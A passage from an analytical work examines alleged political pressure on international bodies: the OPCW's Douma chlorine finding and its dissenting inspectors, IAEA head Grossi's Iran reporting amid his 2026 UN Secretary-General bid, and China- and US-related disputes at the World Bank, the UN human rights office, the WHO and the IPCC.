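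It did so without bringing the cylinders to The Hague for forensic examination. The Team had asked for them, but Syria refused to let them leave the country. The OPCW had them sealed in containers and told Syria not to move them without written consent. According to al-bab (2021), Syria later reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them at a site about 60 kilometres from where they were supposed to be.

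The loss of the cylinders weakens Syria's account more than the OPCW's. If rebels had placed the cylinders by hand where they were found, a forensic examination would have been Syria's best chance of proving it. Syria may have distrusted the OPCW too much to hand the cylinders over, but that doesn't explain why it moved them.

### Henderson's assessment of the cylinders

Henderson thought it more likely that the cylinders were placed by hand than dropped from the air. His 15-page engineering assessment is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the Mission issued its final report. The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics sympathetic to the Syrian government, published the assessment online around 13 May, as the OPCW (2020) recorded in its report on the leak.

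The assessment gave probabilities and reached no firm conclusion, but the Working Group claimed that it proved staging "beyond reasonable doubt". According to al-bab, Henderson had apparently done the assessment on his own initiative, without formal approval. The OPCW told him that it touched on who was responsible, a question outside the Mission's mandate, and that he should give it to the new Investigation and Identification Team.

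This was a poor answer, because whether the cylinders fell or somebody carried them upstairs also affects whether there was an attack at all, which was the Mission's question. But the OPCW did face a real difficulty. The rule that separated use from responsibility did not suit this case, because only the government's side flew helicopters over Douma, and saying that the cylinders had come from the air nearly amounted to naming the culprit.

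The Team did have a mandate to settle the point, and in 2023 it concluded that both cylinders had come from a helicopter. It said it had also looked into alternative explanations from Syria and other states and found nothing concrete to support them. Henderson did not accept this. He defends his assessment in a book, *The Syria Scam*, according to Justin K.P.'s sympathetic review, *In Tell-All Book, OPCW Whistleblower Reveals Deep Corruption and U.S. Manipulation*. In the book he also accepts that there was a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, which Russia and Syria deny, so he is not simply repeating the Russian position.

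### Whelan's draft and the German toxicologists

Whelan was on the Mission's team but had not done the training he needed to enter Douma, so he worked from the OPCW's office in Damascus. He was the main author of a first draft of more than 100 pages. In mid-2018 the OPCW published parts of it as a 34-page interim report and held the rest back for further analysis.

There are two accounts of how this happened. The OPCW says that Whelan and the other drafters "expressly confirmed in writing" that they agreed with the published version. *'Highly Protected'*, by Aaron Mate, a journalist who has campaigned for the two inspectors, describes an earlier episode. Mate writes that the team leader had approved the long draft, and that senior officials then tried to rush out a different version that falsely claimed evidence of a chemical attack. In his account, Whelan found out at the last minute and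 stopped it with an email of protest.

Both accounts may be true. Whelan could have blocked a bad draft and then agreed to a more cautious one, in which case his protest kept the version he objected to most from reaching the public. His own draft left open both a chemical attack and "a non chemical-related incident" as possible explanations for the deaths.

His other complaint is more serious. In June 2018 he and two colleagues consulted military toxicologists in Germany. According to Mate, the toxicologists saw several things that did not fit chlorine:

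- The victims seemed to have died almost at once, without escaping.
- Their bodies lay in piles in the middle of two rooms.
- Foam had come from their mouths and noses quickly and in large amounts.

The head of the OPCW's laboratory at the time recorded that the experts had even raised "the possibility of a staged attack". Whelan's draft included the experts' opinion, but the final report of 2019 did not mention it or the consultation.

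In its 2023 report, the Team answered the point by citing a different toxicologist, whom it did not name, who found the symptoms "overall, consistent with exposure to chlorine gas in very high concentrations". Concentration matters because people can often walk out of a thin cloud of chlorine, but a dense one can overcome them quickly. The gas is also heavier than air, and Lucas (2026), in *Now and Then*, describes victims trapped by descending gas as they tried to get out.

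Mate objects that the Team asked its toxicologist only about selected witnesses' accounts, and that the toxicologist did not address the foam visible in the videos. If he is right, the 2023 report offered a plausible explanation for the speed of the deaths but did not answer the Germans directly. The relief group suspected sarin early on, which suggests that the symptoms were hard to explain and that Assad's defenders did not invent the problem.

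### The inquiry into the leaks

Two days after Henderson's paper appeared online, the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted from the building, shortly before his contract was due to end. In July 2019 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry into possible breaches of confidentiality.

The dispute grew while the inquiry was under way. In October Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented his case to an invited panel in Brussels, at an event organised by the Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks. He convinced the panel, and over the following weeks WikiLeaks published ten internal documents.

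External investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and examined electronic records and audio recordings, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. Henderson declined to be interviewed, and Whelan replied with questions about the procedure. In February 2020 the investigators reported "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality" by both men, whom they called Inspectors A and B. They did not find enough evidence to conclude that Whelan had leaked Henderson's paper.

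Arias told the member states that the two were "not whistleblowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He said they knew only part of the investigation and that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". AP reported that he stood by the 2019 finding.

He may have been right about how much the inspectors knew. Whelan left in 2018, about six months before the final report, and missed the later analysis. But the inquiry examined who had disclosed what, so it could not show that the inspectors were wrong about the cylinders or the foam.

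There was also reason to suspect that Russia was exploiting the dispute. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before Henderson's paper appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made strikingly similar points about the cylinders. Russian intelligence officers had tried to hack the organisation's network a year earlier. These facts help explain why the OPCW treated the leaks as a security problem, but they do not show that Henderson's arguments were wrong.

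### Bustani's attempt to speak

In 2020 José Bustani, whom the OPCW's members had dismissed as Director-General in 2002, tried to address the UN Security Council about Douma. The United States and its allies blocked him, according to Mate's *As US and OPCW move on, Brazil puts Syria cover-up on the record*. The permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions such as whom to invite. An invitation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, so seven members can block one by voting no or abstaining.

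Bustani had left the OPCW 16 years before the attack and had no first-hand knowledge of the investigation, so governments could reasonably doubt that he had new evidence. Still, hearing him would have done them little harm, and refusing to hear a former head of the organisation made them look as if they had something to hide. Bustani and Hans von Sponeck, a former senior UN official, have since led the Berlin Group 21, which campaigns on the Douma investigation.

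### What the tribunal decided

Whelan challenged his censure before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which had ruled for Bustani in 2003. The tribunal gave its judgment in the winter of 2025–26, but the ruling attracted little attention until Mate published an article by Whelan on 30 April 2026.

Both sides agree on the main points of the ruling. The judges found that the OPCW had not given Whelan due process, told it to withdraw its decision against him and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages. He had first asked for €350,000. Whelan also received legal costs, according to *Latest Communication with the new OPCW Director General regarding the unfinished business* (Robinson, 2026). Piers Robinson, who convened the Working Group that published Henderson's paper, called Whelan "vindicated". Whelan (2026) wrote more cautiously that the ruling was not "an absolute win".

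The case was about disciplinary procedure. The tribunal did not rule on whether chlorine killed the people in Douma or whether the OPCW's scientific conclusions were sound.

One of the OPCW's charges in the case was that Whelan had sent Arias two letters, in March and April 2019, containing secret information from toxicology experts. The OPCW noted that this information "was not included in the Final Report". Much of the later confusion comes from this statement, which was an argument by one party, not a finding by the judges. Mate presents it as an admission of censorship. It confirms that the OPCW left out the experts' opinion, but it does not show that the experts were right or why the OPCW omitted their opinion.

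According to Robinson, the OPCW also withdrew its allegation that Whelan had contributed to the leaks, and the proceedings established that his superiors had sidelined him while he was still on the team. If Robinson's account is accurate, it is better evidence of how the OPCW treated Whelan than the size of the award is.

### Brazil's protest

In July 2026 Brazil raised the matter in the OPCW's Executive Council. Its ambassador, Fernando Simas Magalhães, said the tribunal's recent findings had pointed to the exclusion of toxicological opinions from the Douma report. This "may have had an impact on the robustness of the conclusions", he said, and he wanted the issue addressed in "a forward-looking manner". He added that member states were mainly responsible for confidence in the OPCW.

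The ambassador gave the tribunal too much credit, since the evidence came from the OPCW's own argument. He was otherwise restrained, and did not say that the attack was staged or that the finding was wrong. Brazil had his statement published on the OPCW's website, which Mate describes as the first time the toxicologists' opinion had entered the organisation's public records.

The protest did not affect the Council's main business on Syria. The decision to restore Syria's rights, made at the same session, had 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But Brazil is harder to dismiss than Russia, Assad's former ally, whose Permanent Mission to the UN still calls the Douma report a forgery even after the change of government in Damascus. Brazil had no comparable interest in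 protecting Assad, although it had opposed Bustani's dismissal and may still resent it.

On 5 September the Berlin Group 21 wrote to the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior. It asked her to publish the experts' reports, the engineering data, the levels of chlorinated compounds in the samples, and witness interviews with the names removed. The group said it knew of no OPCW response to Brazil.

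### What witnesses have said since Assad fell

Several people who denied the attack in 2018 have since withdrawn their denials. Medics told AFP in 2024 that they had been coerced into denying it. Hassan Diab, now 19, said in an interview published by The Observer in October 2026 that Assad's intelligence services had forced him to make his statement in The Hague by threatening him, including with arrest. His parents and one of the medics also gave their accounts, according to Actualno's *Химическото оръжие на Асад*, a Bulgarian summary of The Observer's report.

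Lucas writes that Russia forced the boy to lie, while Actualno attributes the threats to Syrian intelligence. Another witness implicated both, telling United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, that Syrian intelligence had supplied the story and that the Russians had approved it and told the witnesses to stick to it.

Tawfik Diab lost his wife and four children in the attack. He told NPR that officers had shown him pictures of his dead children and that he had said they were not his (Connecticut Public, 2024). When journalists came, he repeated a rehearsed story about terrorists and gunmen while officers listened. He now says a gas cylinder fell from the sky and left a hole.

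Justin K.P. objects that testimony is easy to coerce or bias in a country as divided as Syria. That is also a fair objection to the new accounts, because former rebels now govern the country and residents may feel pressure to agree with them. But officers were watching the people who made the old denials, and some of those people now describe the same method of coercion to different news organisations. At the very least, the press conference in The Hague no longer counts as evidence that there was no attack. The new testimony is stronger evidence that gas was used than it is on the technical questions, since a boy hiding from the bombing could not say which chemical he breathed.

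### How well supported the finding is

The official finding requires only "reasonable grounds", and the evidence meets that standard. The deaths are the strongest objection to the theory that the attack was staged. Somebody would have had to kill dozens of men, women and children by another method that left no detectable poison, or bring their bodies to the building, and then arrange the cylinders and persuade the survivors to lie. Mate calls the deaths "unexplained", and the critics have not shown how rebels could have caused them. Chlorine from a cylinder explains the deaths, the smell, the traces and the holes, although it doesn't fit some of the symptoms well.

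The 2023 finding that a helicopter dropped the cylinders is slightly less secure, because it depends on all of this being true and on Henderson being wrong about the impacts. Without the cylinders, nobody can repeat the most useful test. Syrian flight records from that evening would be better evidence than further argument about the photographs.

### How the OPCW handled the dissent

The OPCW had good reasons for secrecy. Its rules forbid staff to disclose what they learned at work, even after they leave, as al-bab's *Denying the Obvious* explains. Witnesses in Douma were living under a government that threatened people for talking, and the OPCW could not have protected them if it had allowed each dissatisfied inspector to publish files.

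But the OPCW could have protected witnesses without leaving out the toxicologists' opinion. It could have withheld their names, summarised their reasoning and explained why it had reached a different conclusion. The Team quoted an unnamed toxicologist in 2023, so this was evidently possible. If the Mission had done the same in 2019, readers could have judged the disagreement for themselves, and the leaks would have revealed much less.

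The OPCW also let discipline take the place of examining the evidence. Arias ordered the inquiry while defending the finding that the two men disputed, and then told governments that the men's conclusions were wrong. No outside panel of scientists with access to the full file reviewed their objections. The tribunal later found the disciplinary process unfair. According to Mate, one of the charges against Whelan was that he had written to Arias. Inspectors who see a colleague punished for taking a complaint to the Director-General may decide to keep quiet or go to a journalist.

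This did not protect trust, even though the finding was probably right. It gave Russia an argument to use against every later report, and eventually it troubled Brazil too. Dallafior could still publish the German opinion with names removed and have independent toxicologists respond to it.

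## The IAEA under Grossi, Iran and the race for UN Secretary-General, 2025–2026

Critics of the OPCW's Douma report said that its managers had shaped a finding to suit Western governments. In June 2025 Iran made a similar accusation against Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who has led the IAEA since 2019. Grossi is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto him. For more than a year he has therefore needed the goodwill of all five while reporting on nuclear disputes that involve them.

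### The report and the attack on Iran

On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the IAEA's Board the report it had requested the previous November. He concluded that Iran had run a secret nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that it had failed to declare material and activities at three sites and had never credibly explained them. Iran also held about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi could not confirm that Iran's nuclear work was peaceful, but he stated that the IAEA had no credible indication of a continuing secret programme of the earlier kind, and he did not report that Iran was building a bomb.

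On 12 June the Board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, for the first time since 2005. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution. Nineteen members voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

Iran accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse to attack, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). A few days into the war, Grossi told CNN that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Esmail Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, replied that this came too late. In his view, Grossi had obscured the point in a biased report, Western governments had used the report to pass their resolution, and Israel had used the resolution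 as a pretext for war. Grossi maintained that the report contained little new information and that governments decide on military action for political reasons.

The report and the resolution made the attack easier to defend, but there is less reason to think they caused it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned to attack in April, before the report existed. Eghtesad Online (2025), an Iranian news site, complained that Grossi timed his reports for Board meetings to put political pressure on Iran. But the IAEA routinely reports on Iran before the Board's quarterly meetings, and the Board had asked for this report.

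Iran's complaint about emphasis is harder to dismiss. Before the war, Grossi said repeatedly that he could not be sure Iran's programme was entirely peaceful. He emphasised the lack of proof of a weapon much more once the bombing had started. Both statements were true, and every government on the Board could read both in the report, so the change in emphasis falls well short of showing that he slanted the finding. According to Sowetan's *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026), some critics also think Grossi has gone too far in trying to cut deals with Iran.

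### Threats and lost access

Kayhan, an Iranian newspaper whose editor the Supreme Leader appoints, called for Grossi to be tried and executed as an Israeli agent. Austria gave him police protection. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors in early July. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran suspended cooperation again later that month in a dispute over UN sanctions.

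A second war between the United States and Iran followed in 2026. That year Grossi said he believed almost half of Iran's uranium stockpile was probably still at an underground site in Isfahan, The National reported. He could only estimate this, whereas before June 2025 his inspectors had regularly measured the enriched uranium.

### A candidate in office

Grossi confirmed his candidacy in Washington on 27 August 2025, two months after the United States bombed Iran. The official purpose of his trip was to brief senior officials about Iran. UNN's *IAEA head Grossi wants to become UN Secretary-General and seeks Trump's support* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg article, reports that a dozen senior diplomats and IAEA staff said his strategy relied on the Trump administration and its allies. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said Grossi would be "a huge step up" from the incumbent, António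 Guterres. Grossi denied being the American candidate and said, "I need everyone's support," but needing that support while heading the IAEA gave him a conflict of interest.

A candidate for Secretary-General needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, with no veto from a permanent member, and then the approval of the General Assembly. All five permanent members have a stake in what the IAEA reports. Since March 2022 Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, where the IAEA has stationed a small team. The United States bombed sites that the IAEA inspects. Britain and France helped draft the resolution on Iran, and China voted against it.

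This conflict of interest gives Grossi more reason to avoid offending any permanent member than to side with one of them. A single veto would be enough to stop him, and a report that pleased Washington would probably annoy Moscow or Beijing. He could soften what he says about whichever permanent member is involved, or give each of them something it wants. Sowetan writes that he has spent years trying to keep all five onside. That is useful in a mediator, but an inspector sometimes has to report that one side is wrong.

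Mohamed ElBaradei's similar conflict of interest before his third term lasted about nine months. Grossi's candidacy has already lasted 15.

Another candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, stepped back from her duties as head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, until September 2026 to avoid conflicts of interest. Grossi stayed in his post, saying it would be a "dereliction of duty" to leave, according to Gulf News' *Who are the six candidates vying to lead the UN?*.

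Grossi had a serious reason to stay in his post, since Iran was at war and a nuclear plant in Ukraine was near the front line. But the IAEA had managed with an acting head in 2019, after Yukiya Amano died. Staying also helped Grossi's campaign, because he could present his current work as proof that he would be a good Secretary-General. At a candidates' event in London in May 2026, he said he had seen "first-hand" that it was possible to play a role in conflicts. Grynspan arguably had less need to step back than Grossi did, because UNCTAD does not carry out inspections.

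### Ten straw polls

The Security Council tests support for candidates in secret straw polls. Each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The Council does not publish the results, but they usually leak.

Grossi made a reasonable start in the first Security Council poll on 30 July, with seven members in favour and two against, according to PTI's *Costa Rica's Rebeca Grynspan Emerges Frontrunner In First Informal UNSC Poll* (2026). Opposition to him grew in the second poll, covered in Rioja24's *Rafael Grossi se posiciona como candidato clave para liderar la ONU*, and again in the third, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* (2026).

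On 16 October the permanent members voted on red ballots for the first time. This let diplomats see how many of the five opposed each candidate, but not which members. Two opposed Grossi, according to Goldberg's *It's Now a Three-Way Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026). He reached nine votes in early November, according to La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026), but that poll did not use coloured ballots. When the Council used coloured ballots again on 20 November, three permanent members opposed him, diplomats told Reuters (Times of Israel, *Three veto-wielding Security Council members said to oppose UAE diplomat's candidacy*).

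| Votes on Grossi, 2026 | Encourage | Discourage | No opinion | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poll, 30 July | 7 | 2 | 6 | Not shown |
| Second poll, 21 August | 7 | 6 | 2 | Not shown |
| Third poll, 18 September | 5 | 8 | 2 | Not shown |
| Eighth poll, early November | 9 | 4 | 2 | Not shown |
| Ninth poll, 20 November | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Tenth poll, 30 November | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

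Two permanent members supported Grossi in the tenth poll, according to *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (Wagenheim, 2026). Grynspan led with 11 votes to four, but two permanent members opposed her. Only one permanent member opposed Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, who entered the race in October.

By 4 December the Council had still not agreed on a candidate, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Guterres's term ends on 31 December. According to allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General*, Liberia, which chairs the Council in December, had not set a date for another poll, and the American ambassador had raised the possibility of a caretaker Secretary-General.

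Grossi's term at the IAEA runs until December 2027. If he loses the race for Secretary-General, he can go back to reporting on governments that voted against him, and he may need some of their votes if he wants a third term at the agency.

### The Russian deputy

On 16 November 2026, four days before the ninth poll, Grossi sent the Board a note proposing Alexey Ferapontov as the deputy in charge of the Department of Nuclear Energy. Ferapontov is deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear safety regulator. Ukraine sanctioned him in February 2023 for helping to legitimise Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Rostekhnadzor has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors, according to Digges (2026), in *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*.

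The post was vacant because the IAEA had suspended the previous deputy, Mikhail Chudakov, who is also Russian, in September. He had reportedly promoted a book he wrote under a pseudonym, which contained degrading comments about feminism and LGBT people.

Ukraine's foreign ministry said it objected to Ferapontov's part in the occupation of the plant, not to his citizenship. It added that Grossi's UN candidacy made it especially important to remove any doubt about political influence, according to UNN's *Grossi wants to appoint a Russian official to a senior position*.

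After Grossi confirmed the appointment, Ukraine demanded that he reverse it. A joint statement by its foreign and energy ministries, published in Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official*, cited the article of the IAEA Statute that makes competence and integrity the main criteria for hiring. The statement also called on Board members to have the decision reviewed, but they have few practical options because the decision is Grossi's to make.

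The European Union said it regretted the appointment. Greenpeace wrote to the Board about "Russia's possible leverage" over a Director General who needs Russian support to lead the UN, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine protests IAEA chief's plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official as deputy*.

Russia regards the post as its own. Roman Ustinov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna, said that Soviet or Russian officials had headed the department since the IAEA's founding, according to UA.News' *Grossi Appointed a Russian to a Leadership Position at the IAEA*. He added that some Western Board members had also opposed Ferapontov. The custom is real, and Russia was already insisting on it in 2009, but the Statute does not reserve posts for particular countries. The custom also does not explain why Grossi chose this Russian over one with no connection to the occupied plant.

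Grossi said he had chosen Ferapontov for his technical experience. "When I appoint somebody, I'm not appointing a country," he told reporters, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post*. Kyiv Independent's *'Normal staffing issue'* reported that he later told the BBC the appointment was a "normal staffing issue" and that there had been no public outcry about Chudakov, the previous Russian in the post. But Greenpeace had called for Chudakov's suspension in 2022, as Digges notes.

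Grossi's defence of appointing a Russian also did not address Ukraine's complaint, which was about what this Russian had done. Ferapontov may be a competent regulator and still be a poor choice for an agency that monitors a plant his former employer claims to regulate. In comments that the IAEA circulated in 2025, Russia complained that a report on Ukraine had not mentioned the contacts between Rostekhnadzor and the IAEA's experts at the plant. Russia evidently wants the IAEA to acknowledge Rostekhnadzor's role there. Giving one of Rostekhnadzor's leaders a senior post could make that role seem more normal, although his department at the IAEA does not run inspections.

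### Was there a bargain?

No evidence has emerged that Grossi appointed Ferapontov in return for Russia's vote. Lippold (2026) attacked the appointment at length in *Have Our International Organizations Lost Their Minds?* but found no sign of a payment or a deal. In his note, Grossi also proposed an American for the management post, the so-called "American seat". He may have been following custom with both countries, but a candidate who wanted to keep both Washington and Moscow content would have made the same two choices.

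The suspicion is plausible. Lippold cites a CBS News report that in 2017 Russia obtained the leadership of a new UN counter-terrorism office through a deal over the selection of the Secretary-General. The two sides would not even need to discuss such a bargain. Grossi knew that Russia wanted the post and could veto him, so he could hope for its goodwill without a promise.

Grossi could easily have avoided much of the suspicion. Ferapontov is due to start work in early 2027, when the next Secretary-General should already be in office. Grossi could have appointed an acting head of the department and named a permanent deputy after the Council had decided. He could also have asked Moscow for a different candidate.

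The appearance of a bargain matters because both sides in the war have to accept what the IAEA reports about Zaporizhzhia. If its experts report that they cannot tell who shelled the plant, that may be an honest finding, but Ukrainians would now have a reason to wonder whether Grossi wanted to spare Russia. Amano's private assurances to American diplomats raised similar doubts when they leaked in 2010.

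### Do the votes against Grossi show independence?

Three permanent members opposed Grossi in the last two polls, and his supporters could take this as a sign that he has not done the great powers' bidding. He has annoyed Russia. In comments that the IAEA published in 2025, Russia accused the secretariat of interpreting the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia too freely and "categorically" rejected the suggestion that its guards and troops endangered the plant. Russia thinks Grossi has exceeded his authority in Ukraine, according to Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN*.

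Others think he has been too soft on Russia. Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, told Digges that the IAEA had adopted a position of "practical non-intervention" when Russian troops attacked and seized Ukrainian nuclear sites.

The polls don't settle this, because nobody outside the Council knows which permanent members voted against Grossi. La Nación reported that Russia had criticised him publicly, whereas Greenpeace says that President Putin endorsed him in September 2025. Even if the three votes were known, they could have little to do with his inspections:

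- China reportedly has reservations because it sees him as close to Washington, which is a complaint about partiality.
- Britain may object to his links with Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who has revived the dispute over the Falkland Islands.
- China and the United States have both publicly favoured choosing a woman.
- France or Britain may have turned against him over Ferapontov, since the number of permanent members opposing him rose from two to three between mid-October and 20 November.

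Every other candidate also had at least one permanent member against them in the tenth poll, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Two permanent members opposed Grynspan, even though she has issued no inspection reports that they could object to.

Grossi's reports are better evidence of his independence. In May 2025, while Israel was preparing to attack Iran, he told the Board that he had no credible indication of a current Iranian nuclear weapons programme. His staff described Russian forces as a danger to Zaporizhzhia when he already needed Russia not to veto him as Secretary-General. There is no clear sign that his ambitions have changed what the IAEA finds. The Ferapontov appointment gives more cause for doubt, because the head of an inspectorate has much more personal discretion over appointments than over measurements.

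Term limits would not remove this temptation. Ivonne Baki, one of Grossi's rivals, has proposed a single five-year term for the Secretary-General, so that the holder can make tough decisions without worrying about re-election. A similar rule at the IAEA would not have stopped Grossi from seeking the Security Council's votes for a different job, and would have given him more reason to look for one.

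## American and Chinese pressure on other international bodies

The United States led the campaigns against José Bustani and Mohamed ElBaradei, and Russia cast the vetoes over Syria. China opposed the United States in several of these disputes, but there is no public sign that it ever tried to remove the sitting head of an arms inspectorate. Evidence of how China treats officials who report on it has to come from other bodies, chiefly the World Bank, the UN human rights office and the World Health Organization (WHO). None of them is an inspectorate or can enter a country without its government's consent.

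American pressure is also better documented than Chinese pressure. Much of the evidence on it comes from leaked cables and from officials who talked to newspapers. Chinese diplomacy has had no comparable leak, so its known cases are mostly ones in which somebody inside an organisation complained or the pressure failed, and quiet pressure that worked may be unrecorded.

### China's score at the World Bank

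The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. China came 78th in the edition for 2017, and Chinese officials complained to the Bank's leaders that the ranking ignored their reforms. China was heading for 85th place days before the next edition came out in October 2017, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

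In January 2021 the Bank hired a law firm to trace "improper changes" to the data. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that staff first considered adding Hong Kong's figures to China's score. When that failed, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, "became directly involved". Staff then modified the indicators for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes, and China finished 78th again.

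Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators also described pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Kim, to change the method in China's favour, and presumed that Kim had ordered it. Georgieva, who was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when the findings came out, told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021, said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in office.

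China does not seem to have threatened anyone, even by the investigators' account. The Bank was asking its members for more capital and counted on China to play a key role, so its managers had their own reason to please China. China was also not the only beneficiary. The investigators examined improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, publicly questioned Chile's scores in January 2018 and resigned twelve days later, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank.

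Staff did not report the irregularities internally until June 2020. The Bank's board released the investigators' findings on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, *Statement on release of investigation into data irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021). The Bank scrapped the rankings the same day, saying trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank, 2021).

### The Xinjiang report

Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, became UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in September 2018. That month she asked China for unrestricted access to all its regions, after reports that it was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang on a large scale. Three years later she had made no progress on access, and she said her office was finalising an assessment from the information it had, according to *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* by ISHR, a Geneva human rights group.

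Bachelet took almost another year to publish the report. In May 2022 she visited China, and critics called the trip a propaganda win for Beijing. Chinese diplomats lobbied to stop the release, according to Index on Censorship. In August Bachelet said she was under "tremendous pressure to release or not to release the report". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found it bewildering that she compared the pressure from the two sides, since one of them was the government under investigation.

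The assessment appeared at 11:47 pm on 31 August 2022, 13 minutes before Bachelet's term ended, according to The New Arab's *Long-awaited UN report reveals China may be committing 'crimes against humanity'* (2022). It concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity, and it came with a 131-page response from China. That response may have contributed to the late hour. Turkistan Times' *China’s treatment of Uyghurs may be crime against humanity* reports that China delivered it at the last moment, with names and pictures that Bachelet's staff had to black out.

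It is unclear how much of the delay China caused. Index on Censorship writes that the office had completed the report by September 2021, whereas AFP wrote that it had been in the making for about a year when it came out. Bachelet may also have held it back to protect her visit. Still, she published an unwelcome finding at the end of her term, when she could no longer lose the post, and her successor had to deal with Beijing's anger.

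China then stopped governments from discussing the report. In October 2022 Western states asked the UN Human Rights Council only to debate it, and the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The finding stayed on the record, but no governing body took it up.

### The origin of COVID-19

The evidence the WHO lacked on the origin of COVID-19 was in China. A team of international and Chinese scientists spent about a month in Wuhan in early 2021. In March they reported that a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely" and that import on frozen goods was "possible". Fortune (2021) reported that the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not believe the assessment had been "extensive enough" and asked for fuller data in future. The United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries also criticised the study.

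Tedros said this about a year before governments had to decide on his second term, which he won unopposed. The weak point was the WHO's inability to make China hand over anything, rather than the security of his job.

The WHO set up a new panel of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, or SAGO. In early 2023 researchers found genetic sequences from Wuhan's Huanan market in GISAID, a shared database. China's disease control agency had placed them there three years after collecting the samples. The files soon became unavailable. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* called for all such data to be made public.

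SAGO's final report came out on 27 June 2025. It found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not settle the matter. The WHO had asked China for three things and received none of them:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from people who caught the disease early on,
- more detail about the animals on sale at Wuhan's markets,
- information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

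China's health commission replied that it had shared its data and that "certain countries and individuals" had manipulated the report, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Global News reported that one panel member resigned and three had their names taken off the report. In *COVID's origins*, a Nature article, 23 of the original 27 members wrote that the origin would remain uncertain until the requests were met or more data appeared.

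Germany and the United States also withheld information. The panel asked both countries about unpublished intelligence mentioned in the press and received nothing, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive*. Tedros said that neither the WHO nor the panel had seen such reports or the data behind them (CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*). China's refusal did more damage, because patient samples are primary evidence, while an intelligence report is an interpretation of evidence. But it is awkward for Western governments to demand openness from China while withholding their own intelligence.

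### Two heads whom Washington replaced

The United States has more often targeted the head of an organisation. On 19 November 1996 it vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt as UN Secretary-General, although the other 14 members of the Security Council voted for him. The Clinton administration said he had been too slow to reform the UN. The United States owed the UN more than $1 billion at the time, and the administration needed a sceptical Congress to approve payment. Boutros-Ghali had also angered the administration over Bosnia. He later linked the veto to his decision in May 1996 to publish a UN report that found Israel's shelling of a UN compound at Qana, in Lebanon, was unlikely to have been a mistake.

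The United States had too many motives for anyone to isolate the effect of the Qana report. It needed no allies for its veto, chose which reasons to give, and got a new Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, within a month.

In April 2002 the United States helped replace Robert Watson as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. An ExxonMobil lobbyist had sent the White House a memo in February 2001 asking whether Watson could be replaced at American request. The United States later backed Rajendra Pachauri of India instead of its own incumbent. Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49 on 19 April, three days before the OPCW dismissed Bustani.

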